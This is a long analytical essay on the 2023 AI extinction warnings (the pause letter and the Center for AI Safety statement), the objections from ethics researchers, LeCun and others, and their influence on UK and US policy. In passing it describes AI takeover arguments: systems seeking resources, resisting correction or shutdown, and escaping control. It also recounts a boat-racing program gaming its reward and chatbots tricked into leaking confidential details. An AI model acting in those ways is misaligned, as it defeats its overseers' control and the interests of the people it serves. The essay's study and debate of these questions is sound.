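# Objections to AI extinction warnings put to governments in 2023

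## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the objections to them

In 2023 scientists and company executives warned governments, in two short public texts, that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe for humanity. The second text explicitly mentioned human extinction. Within months the British prime minister had called an international summit on AI safety and the US president had signed an executive order on the technology. Researchers who study discrimination by automated systems, civil-rights organisations, trade unions, some computer scientists and developers of freely available models wrote to the same governments to object. They argued that extinction was the wrong risk to put first, or not a real risk. They were objecting to the extinction framing, which presents the possible end of humanity, or a comparable catastrophe, as the main reason for governments to act on AI.

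Both sides were reacting to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. AI researchers disagreed about how dangerous the technology would become. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) reported a 2022 survey in which about half the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly including extinction, above 10 per cent, while a quarter put it at zero.

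### The two warnings

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for lasting measures: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 1,100 people had signed when the letter became public on 29 March, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the count later reached 31,810. The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

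The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The letter includes a question about whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. In Communications of the ACM, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec reported the views of 37 signatories, collected through interviews and questionnaires. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. They agreed that companies were releasing models too fast, with too little testing, when even experts could not fully explain how the models behaved. A signature on the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that the signer feared extinction.

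The extinction statement left less room for that. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released it on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and calls for making its reduction "a global priority". It does not ask for a pause, a regulator or a law. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers that day. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed. The Center kept the statement short deliberately. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to help them do so.

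The British government took up the warnings quickly, though it had begun the year largely leaving AI alone. In a March white paper, it had called it premature to regulate the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) listed the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that, in the week of the extinction statement, Sunak told broadcasters the government was "looking very carefully at this". The government announced the summit on 7 June. It also redirected a £100 million taskforce, created to build up British AI capability, towards safety and chose Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed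 the pause letter, to lead it.

The US government responded more cautiously. When a reporter raised the warnings at the end of March and quoted a prediction that everyone on Earth would die, the White House press secretary chuckled at the delivery and pointed to a "comprehensive blueprint" in place since October, according to The Independent. This was the AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 document that sets five principles for automated systems. On 4 April President Joe Biden said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*). A month later Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives, and the White House (2023) account of the meeting listed civil rights, privacy and jobs alongside safety and security. The day after the extinction statement, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security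 Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. He spoke of promise and peril without repeating the word "extinction", and ended by saying "we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, 2023, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*).

### Three objections under one label

Press coverage tended to divide people into those worried about the future and those worried about the present. *Views on AI aren't binary* (December 2023) disputed that division in its title. The critics alone held at least three separate positions, and a person could hold any one without the other two.

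Ethics researchers, civil-rights groups and unions mostly argued about priority. They demanded that AI policy start from harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful arrest, job loss and disinformation, a position known here as the present-harms agenda. Four researchers who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models that the pause letter cites, made this case in a public reply within days. Many in this group added the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace this claim through a *Nature* editorial and remarks by Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so their account comes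 partly from one side of the dispute. Someone can accept these objections and still believe extinction is possible, as long as they think discrimination by a system in use today has the stronger claim on a legislator's time.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, called bias, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning" in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) and said that the two sets of problems were not mutually exclusive. This was logically correct, but it did not address the objection, which was about what a government does first with limited officials and parliamentary time.

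Some computer scientists raised a different objection, that the argument that AI could cause extinction does not work or comes too early to guide policy. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual form of that argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. A system that keeps running and gathers resources can reach almost any goal more easily, so a capable system would tend to try to do both. A system able to improve itself might surpass human intelligence, and could then resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

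A critic needs to refute only one of those steps. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, and she called the whole scenario "very unlikely and speculative". She also made the distraction claim in that interview, which helps explain why readers treated the two objections as one. The philosophical dispute continues, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the resource-seeking step and contends that governments' interest in the risk exceeds what the argument supports. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Even a fully successful challenge to the resource-seeking step would not rule out this route, because it does not require a machine with goals of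 its own.

The remaining objection was to the rules that the warnings might inspire. During 2023, British and American policy circles took up the idea of regulating "frontier AI", the UK government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. Supporters considered this a light touch because the rules would bind only a handful of very large developers. Critics replied, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* records, that such rules would centralise power. Compulsory testing and licensing cost a small company proportionally far more than a large one. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Holding developers responsible for every later use could amount to a ban on such models. Open-source advocates and some investors therefore suspected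 regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

More than one of the groups was suspicious of the companies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the AI-ethics scholar Joanna Bryson calling the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". It also notes a point associated with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, that some leading signatories ran the companies that could have stopped developing AI.

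Critics who agreed about motives disagreed about remedies. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wanted "democratic regulation and independent oversight" because AI was already causing problems (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023). Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, also strongly disliked the extinction framing, but he wrote that "dystopian narratives" had driven AI policy and that governments should wait to see what problems developed, then deal with them piecemeal (Mahoning Matters, *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden*, 2023). A law making developers liable for discriminatory output would please a civil-rights group and alarm a small open-source project. The technical objection doesn't favor either side, because someone who thinks the extinction argument fails may want strict rules on facial recognition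 or no new rules at all.

Accepting the extinction framing also did not commit a government to regulating. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, the prime minister quoted the extinction statement word for word and then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Thierer could have welcomed that answer while rejecting the extinction framing. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, told reporters that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it.

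### How to tell whether a message changed a decision

The warnings, the objections and the official acts came close together.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–29 March | The Future of Life Institute dates, then publicises, the pause letter |
| End of March | The *Stochastic Parrots* authors reply |
| 4 May | Harris meets four chief executives at the White House |
| 24 May | Sunak meets three chief executives; Downing Street mentions "existential threats" |
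| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the AI safety summit |
| June–October | Civil-rights groups write to the White House |
| 13 September–6 December | US senator Chuck Schumer holds his AI Insight Forums |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in London |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order; unions and civil-society groups publish a letter to Sunak |
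| 31 October | Open-source advocates publish a joint statement |
| 1–2 November | Harris speaks in London; governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue a declaration |

A message influenced a government if the government would have decided differently without it. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the letters, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes in three kinds: the message came before the decision, its wording or demands reappear in the official text, or insiders say that it mattered.

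Political scientists who study lobbying work with similar material. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three methods: tracing each step from a group's action to the outcome, comparing the outcome with what the group wanted, and asking participants and observers who had influence. Timing is used only in the first method, as one piece of evidence alongside the group's access to officials, the officials' response, and the group's satisfaction or disappointment afterwards.

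Timing alone is weak evidence that a warning caused a government decision, because one earlier event can cause both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists the pause letter, the extinction statement, Biden's order and the new government safety institutes in sequence, and infers that the perceived harm of losing control of AI drives state policy. But the sequence would have been the same if ChatGPT had alarmed scientists and ministers separately. Swoboda and colleagues apply the same reasoning to investment in AI. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge in investment, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both.

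The extinction statement may have influenced Sunak less than his private meeting with three executives did. He announced the summit eight days after the statement, and UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the experts' warning of the week before. But Downing Street had already mentioned "existential threats" in connection with the meeting on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared. The three executives all signed the statement afterwards, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that they had pressed Sunak on both the severity of the risk and the idea of a British-led summit.

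It is also hard to tell whether the objectors influenced policy in Washington. Civil-rights groups wrote from June onwards, and the October order dealt with civil rights, but the administration had taken up the subject before they wrote. The vice president named threats to security together with infringements of civil rights and privacy in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), of 4 May, and the AI Bill of Rights was older than either warning.

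Matching distinctive wording between texts is a better test. Sunak's verbatim quotation in October can have only one source, and he explained that leaders have a responsibility to act when the developers themselves warn of such risks. The same speech also reflects the other side, though less clearly. Sunak conceded that some experts thought the danger would never materialise, and he promised that a new safety institute would study bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. It is much harder to tell whether those passages came from a particular critic.

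Shared demands are weaker still. The pause letter asked for watermarking, and Biden's order told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on it. But Biden had his own reasons. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports an interview in which his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing about voice cloning.

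Reed's account is testimony, and Dür warns that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, while officials insist that nobody influenced them. The witnesses on Sunak also disagree. Tudorache said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, but he was defending a rival approach to regulation. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that the prime minister chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the Group of Seven. Both accounts could be true, since the letter may have raised the subject and diplomacy may have determined the summit's scope.

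Dür recommends combining methods because their errors run in opposite directions. Comparing outcomes with demands tends to overestimate influence, since a group can get what it wanted for reasons unconnected with its efforts. Step-by-step tracing tends to underestimate it, since private meetings leave gaps in the record. He adds that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. This makes the objectors' influence especially hard to measure, because open-source advocates were partly asking governments not to act. If a minister quietly dropped a licensing scheme after hearing from them, nothing in the published text could be matched to their letter.

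## The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the pause letter

The pause letter's first sentence was about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and its first footnote cited the 2021 paper *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence. The paper's authors did not think AI had such intelligence, and four of them published a reply on 31 March 2023.

Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major also worked when they wrote the paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics research. Margaret Mitchell is a different person from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. By 2023 Margaret Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Gebru ran the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which published the reply.

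Fortune reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. Mitchell signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and three other contributors left their names off, which is why the reply came from the paper's "listed authors". Bender (2022) later credited the three in a lecture, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

### What the 2021 paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models were becoming too big. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict words from the words around them, and companies were competing to build larger ones. The researchers first considered the environmental harm, citing an estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. They pointed out that people in the Maldives would suffer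 from the warming, while nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also examined the data used to train language models. OpenAI had collected text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make the skew worse. The makers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which also suppressed sites that gay and transgender people had built for themselves. The paper recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document.

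"Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that a model trained only on text joins words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning because they assume that fluent language has a speaker behind it. The danger is that nobody is accountable for the text. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them".

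Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That defence fails for the Stochastic Parrots paper because the sentence attributes the danger to machines that rival human intelligence, while Bender and colleagues attributed it to machines that understand nothing and that people mistake for something more. Among the other researchers cited in the letter, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, while Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

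### The statement of 31 March

In the summary that opens DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Much of the rest of the statement depends on this claim. If companies cause the harm, the law should bind companies, and speculation about what a machine might do by itself directs attention to the wrong party.

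They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", calling such language "fearmongering and AI hype" in a passage quoted by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that it encourages people to trust a chatbot's output uncritically and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) next criticized longtermism, the view that improving the far future, with its vast number of possible people, is a leading moral priority. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI systems already in use. They said the letter had left out several of these harms: companies exploited workers and took data on a huge scale, synthetic media reproduced oppression and damaged the supply of information, and a few people were gaining power at everyone else's expense. In a footnote,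 the four objected that the letter listed eugenics as a "potentially catastrophic" technology, when it was a real practice that had been doing harm since the nineteenth century.

The charge of omission was somewhat harsh. The pause letter did call for liability for harm and ask about propaganda and lost jobs, though it presented these mainly as problems that more powerful systems would bring. The argument about longtermism has a different weakness, since the Future of Life Institute's motives for writing the letter do not settle whether its prediction is wrong. The four offered no detailed case that future systems would stay under control. They objected mainly to the letter's priorities, and also claimed that it exaggerated what existing systems could do.

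They asked governments for rules on three matters:

- **Transparency.** Companies should always make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and should document and disclose their training data and the design of their models.
- **Accountability.** The companies that build and deploy these systems should carry the burden of making them safe and should answer for what they produce.
- **Labour.** Regulators should prevent exploitative working practices. The four also wanted a say for the people most affected, including workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants facing "digital border walls".

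The four accepted the letter's call for watermarking and for systems that record where a piece of media came from. They said they had proposed such measures in 2021, but their paper that year had only raised watermarking as a question, while discussing how to keep large models available for speech recognition. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either.

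The two sides disagreed most sharply about the pause itself. The letter's signatories wrote of giving society time to adapt to the disruption that AI would cause. The four Stochastic Parrots authors replied that the race to build larger systems was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. A government could therefore change the direction of the race as well as its speed.

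### Narayanan, Kapoor and an editorial in Nature

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had replied two days earlier. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were among the main risks of AI, but argued that the letter had chosen a speculative version of each.

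They thought that spreading propaganda was harder than writing it, and that the more immediate danger was people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, and noted that the people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. They also pointed out that users had already tricked most chatbots into leaking confidential details. An attacker who hijacked an AI assistant could do much worse, even if the underlying model did not improve.

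Narayanan and Kapoor mainly added an argument about remedies. They argued that governments can contain nuclear weapons because few people can build them, but language models were becoming cheap, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection law, applied differently to different uses, such as search engines and medical tools. They also feared that alarm would give companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had already cited the risk of disinformation when it withheld details of GPT-4.

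The laptop example is weaker than it looks because that model was in the same class as GPT-3, while the letter proposed pausing only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could build. Mitchell raised a more awkward problem when she told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation used in training could serve as the threshold.

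Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor dismissed concerns about the distant future. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. Researchers later tested this distraction claim. On 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, Narayanan returned to the subject in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They observed that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had by then taken up the risk of extinction. They argued that the people who control a technology have historically been more dangerous than the technology itself.

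A June editorial in *Nature* argued that if governments believe AI is all-powerful, they compete to own it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also objected that a rather uniform group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion while other communities were left out. The point about competition is plausible, but it fits the pause letter badly, because the letter's organisers wanted more regulation and a slower race.

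### Answers from the organisers and the signatories

The Future of Life Institute published its answers to critics on the same day as the four researchers' statement. In response to the charge of hype, it said it assumed that human-level AI was possible "and sooner than many expected", but conceded that it might be wrong. It added that existing systems were already dangerous, citing a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate new biochemical weapons. To show that it cared about present harms, it listed its support for the EU's AI law and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI.

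The Future of Life Institute made the same point in a campaign that October. It published a letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI policy, asking for three American policies to deal with "both present harms and emerging threats". The letter appears in the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. A single letter could evidently make both sets of demands, though it is hard to know whether criticism of the pause letter prompted the change.

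Later events have supported the institute's view of AI capabilities. By 2026 the best models could do far more than GPT-4, and it was much harder to call "human-competitive" performance hype. The reply's demands about labour and liability are unaffected, because they never depended on the models being weak.

Many signatories did not share the institute's outlook. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), the full account of the interviews mentioned earlier, gives no exact count of those who feared extinction, but reports that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

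Some signatories were angry about harms that Gebru and colleagues had accused the letter of ignoring. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, complained that outsourced content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Others worried about misinformation or the power of a few companies. By contrast, James Koppel, a software specialist, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to pursue it.

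Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course at MIT. They emailed 143 early signatories, choosing people with public addresses and adding extra ones from MIT, and about three-quarters did not reply. The sample was too small and skewed to show what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but the results do show that Gebru and colleagues had less reason than they supposed to be dismayed by the number of computing professionals who signed. A minister who read the letter, however, would have seen eminent names beneath a warning about losing control of civilisation, with no sign of the signatories' reservations.

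### How the reply reached officials

Reuters reported the objections on 31 March, Fox Business quoted the statement at length, and PC Gamer printed its list of harms. In August, Bender continued the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article written with Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director. They wrote that good regulation needed research into existing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

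The pause letter drew official responses sooner. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, answered it on Twitter, according to The Conversation. The Future of Life Institute said that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press member states to act on the agency's ethical principles for AI. If so, the letter was helping a programme fairly close to the concerns of critics who called the letter a distraction.

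Mitchell and Narayanan later presented their views to senators at Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums. Senators may have invited them as much for their earlier research as for anything they wrote about the pause letter.

The effect of the March 2023 statement is also hard to detect in government documents. In *AI System Documentation* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reported that many people who answered its consultation wanted developers to document their training data and design choices, perhaps by law. One response that NTIA cited relied on "model cards", short standard descriptions of a model that Mitchell, Gebru and others had proposed in 2019. Their technical work had clearly reached officials, but it had been available for four years before the statement came out.

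Disclosure has advanced further than the four researchers' other demands. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes disclosure requirements in a Californian law on training data and in the EU's AI Act, but warns of fallacies in relying on disclosure. The US standards agency, NIST, has moved more tentatively. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed templates for documenting datasets and models, but asked reviewers which parts should be required and which only suggested. None of these measures adopts the stricter 2021 rule that developers should collect only as much text as they can document.

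The demand about labour has made less progress. DAIR lists the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content among the harms that have accelerated since the paper appeared, and neither the Californian law nor the AI Act sets these workers' pay or conditions.

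## Yann LeCun and other computer scientists who rejected the extinction warning

Yann LeCun argued that the prediction of extinction was wrong, whereas Gebru and her colleagues argued mainly about what governments should deal with first. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, so officials who took Hinton and Bengio seriously had reason to listen to him too.

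LeCun also had a stake in the outcome. He was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away the weights of its LLaMA models and would have been hurt by rules against doing so. He conceded in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, that working at Meta influenced his opinion "to some extent". But he had published part of his argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), more than three years before LLaMA existed.

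### The argument

In June 2023, at a Meta event in Paris, LeCun called the fear of extinction "preposterous", as Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported. His interviews and testimony over the next few months contain four premises:

1. The language models of 2023 cannot plan and can barely reason, and making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence.
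2. Being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate anyone.
3. Engineers can build future systems around fixed objectives and guardrails that the systems cannot break.
4. Engineers make a technology safe while they develop it, as they did with aircraft, and they can abandon it if they fail.

LeCun concluded that the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential risk, that engineers could deal with the dangers of later systems as they designed them, and that governments had no reason to restrict research in the meantime.

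### Language models and planning

LeCun told TIME that language models had surprised him but were an "off-ramp" from the highway towards intelligent machines. In September 2023 he told senators that a language model asked for a plan retrieves one from its training and adapts it, which he considered closer to memory than to planning. Only systems for games such as Go and poker, he said, could really plan. He wrote in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no robot could do so. In a Financial Times interview that Today in the Markets reposted, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

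Hinton and Bengio were more impressed by the same models. Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "but I think they soon may be" (West, 2023, *AI won't destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist*). Bengio told a Senate subcommittee in July that recent advances had led all three prizewinners, including LeCun, to revise their estimates of when machines would match people's broad abilities (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

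LeCun and Hinton gave opposite advice, but their estimates of when AI might reach human level were closer than their public quarrel suggested. In a June interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, LeCun said that Hinton had cut his estimate from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. Three months later LeCun asked senators to imagine human-level AI "a decade or two from now", adding that the number might be wrong.

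Later developments have counted against LeCun's view of planning. By late 2026 language models worked as agents that often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. These results are hard to describe as retrieving old plans. His narrower claim, that size and data alone would not be enough, has held up better, because developers also began training models to work through problems step by step. His dishwasher example is about learning from the physical world, so success in code and mathematics does not test it.

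LeCun also bet in the interview with The Hub that "autoregressive" language models, which generate text piece by piece, would disappear within five years because developers would replace them with systems that were easier to control. The bet runs until mid-2028, but in late 2026 language models were still the leading AI systems.

LeCun said that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected them to reach human-level intelligence by growing larger should expect the result to be unsafe as well. He was not worried, because he thought they would never reach that level. His argument therefore becomes less reassuring as these models improve.

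LeCun has kept to the same approach. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would develop systems that can understand the physical world, reason and plan.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun thought people who feared a machine takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He told TIME that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and they do not try to dominate one another. Even among people, he said, the most intelligent are rarely the ones who want to lead.

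In a later interview, TIME journalist Billy Perrigo objected to LeCun that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun replied that the urge is not correlated with intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If developers build many capable systems and a few of them seek power, those few could be dangerous even if the rest are harmless.

A more serious problem is that the usual argument for extinction risk rests on resources being useful for almost any goal, not on machines wanting to dominate. Max Tegmark, who debated LeCun in Toronto that June, gave The Hub the example of people who cut down rainforests to make money and drove species extinct as a by-product. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), Russell described the problem as keeping power "over entities that will eventually become more powerful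 than us". That problem would exist even if the entities had no interest in status. LeCun's point about orangutans rebuts the fear, familiar from films, of machines that want to dominate, but it leaves open whether a machine could cause a catastrophe while pursuing an ordinary task.

### Guardrails and jet engines

LeCun proposed a design he called "objective-driven AI" to address the problem of badly chosen goals. Such a system would plan its answer before giving it, and would consider only answers that satisfied built-in constraints. He told TIME that writing these constraints would be less difficult than people supposed, because it resembled writing laws.

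Machines can find loopholes in their instructions, as people do in laws. At the September hearing another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, described a program that was supposed to race a boat around a course. Its programmers had specified the reward badly, and it learned to crash the boat because that scored more points. This program was simple, but a more capable system would presumably be better at finding loopholes. LeCun was also inconsistent about how far his design had got. He told The Hub that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works", but a moment later he said that he had a solution and was not worried.

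LeCun compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable over decades of testing, and no airline would have put a thousand passengers on an untried aircraft. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died during this trial and error. The industry could learn from each crash because most people were not on board, but if the first serious failure of an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

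LeCun replied that no such sudden failure would happen. He said developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation, switch them off when necessary and improve them gradually. If they could not make the systems safe, they would stop, as the United States had stopped work on nuclear-powered rockets. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," he told The Hub.

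Competition makes that doubtful. Tegmark argued that companies and armies that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that hand them over. Senator Marco Rubio, who had no connection with the extinction campaign, raised the same worry at the September hearing when he asked whether a country at war could risk limiting its AI if the enemy did not. LeCun's aviation example applies less well to war, because passengers can refuse to fly, but a general who believes the other side already has the aircraft may not feel able to refuse them.

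On deliberate misuse, LeCun said that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people because there were more of them and they had more funding. He cited Facebook, where AI had greatly improved the detection of hate speech. That example does not extend to pathogens, because nobody can delete a pathogen after it appears the way a platform can delete a post.

### The charge against company leaders

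On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. In the same post on X, which DailyAI reproduced, he told Hinton and Bengio that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He wrote that if regulators ended open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees.

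Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain and an adjunct professor at Stanford, made a similar accusation the next day. In an Australian Financial Review interview quoted by TechNewsWorld, he said that large companies that did not want to compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) described the public row that followed.

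Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. This is a good reply, since neither he nor Bengio, a university professor, had an AI company's market share to protect, and LeCun had accused them only of helping the lobbyists. But it does not clear the executives, whose warning sounded sincere but who also had a commercial reason to want rules that small rivals could not afford.

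Meta had commercial reasons too. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that technology companies on both sides were lobbying hard for rules that suited them. The charge gave governments a reason to look closely at who would benefit from a licence, but it was not evidence that extinction was impossible.

The political argument has held up better than the claim about planning. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found the industry still divided in August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread too fast to contain. Open weights still prevented monopoly, but a released model could not be recalled, which became a more serious drawback as models grew better at hacking and acting independently.

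### What LeCun told governments

LeCun testified to the US Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. The committee published the transcript as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2024). The hearing was about national security and competition with China. The senators did not ask him about extinction, and he did not raise it. His language was much milder than in his interviews. He said AI was "quite far" from human intelligence, praised the voluntary safety commitments Meta and other companies had made to the White House, and called for common international standards.

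LeCun spent most of his testimony on open source. He argued that AI would become basic infrastructure like the internet, that many people testing a model would find its faults sooner, and that openness kept the United States ahead. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what exactly he was proposing, LeCun answered that the law should not require companies to open their models, but that open models should not be "regulated out of existence".

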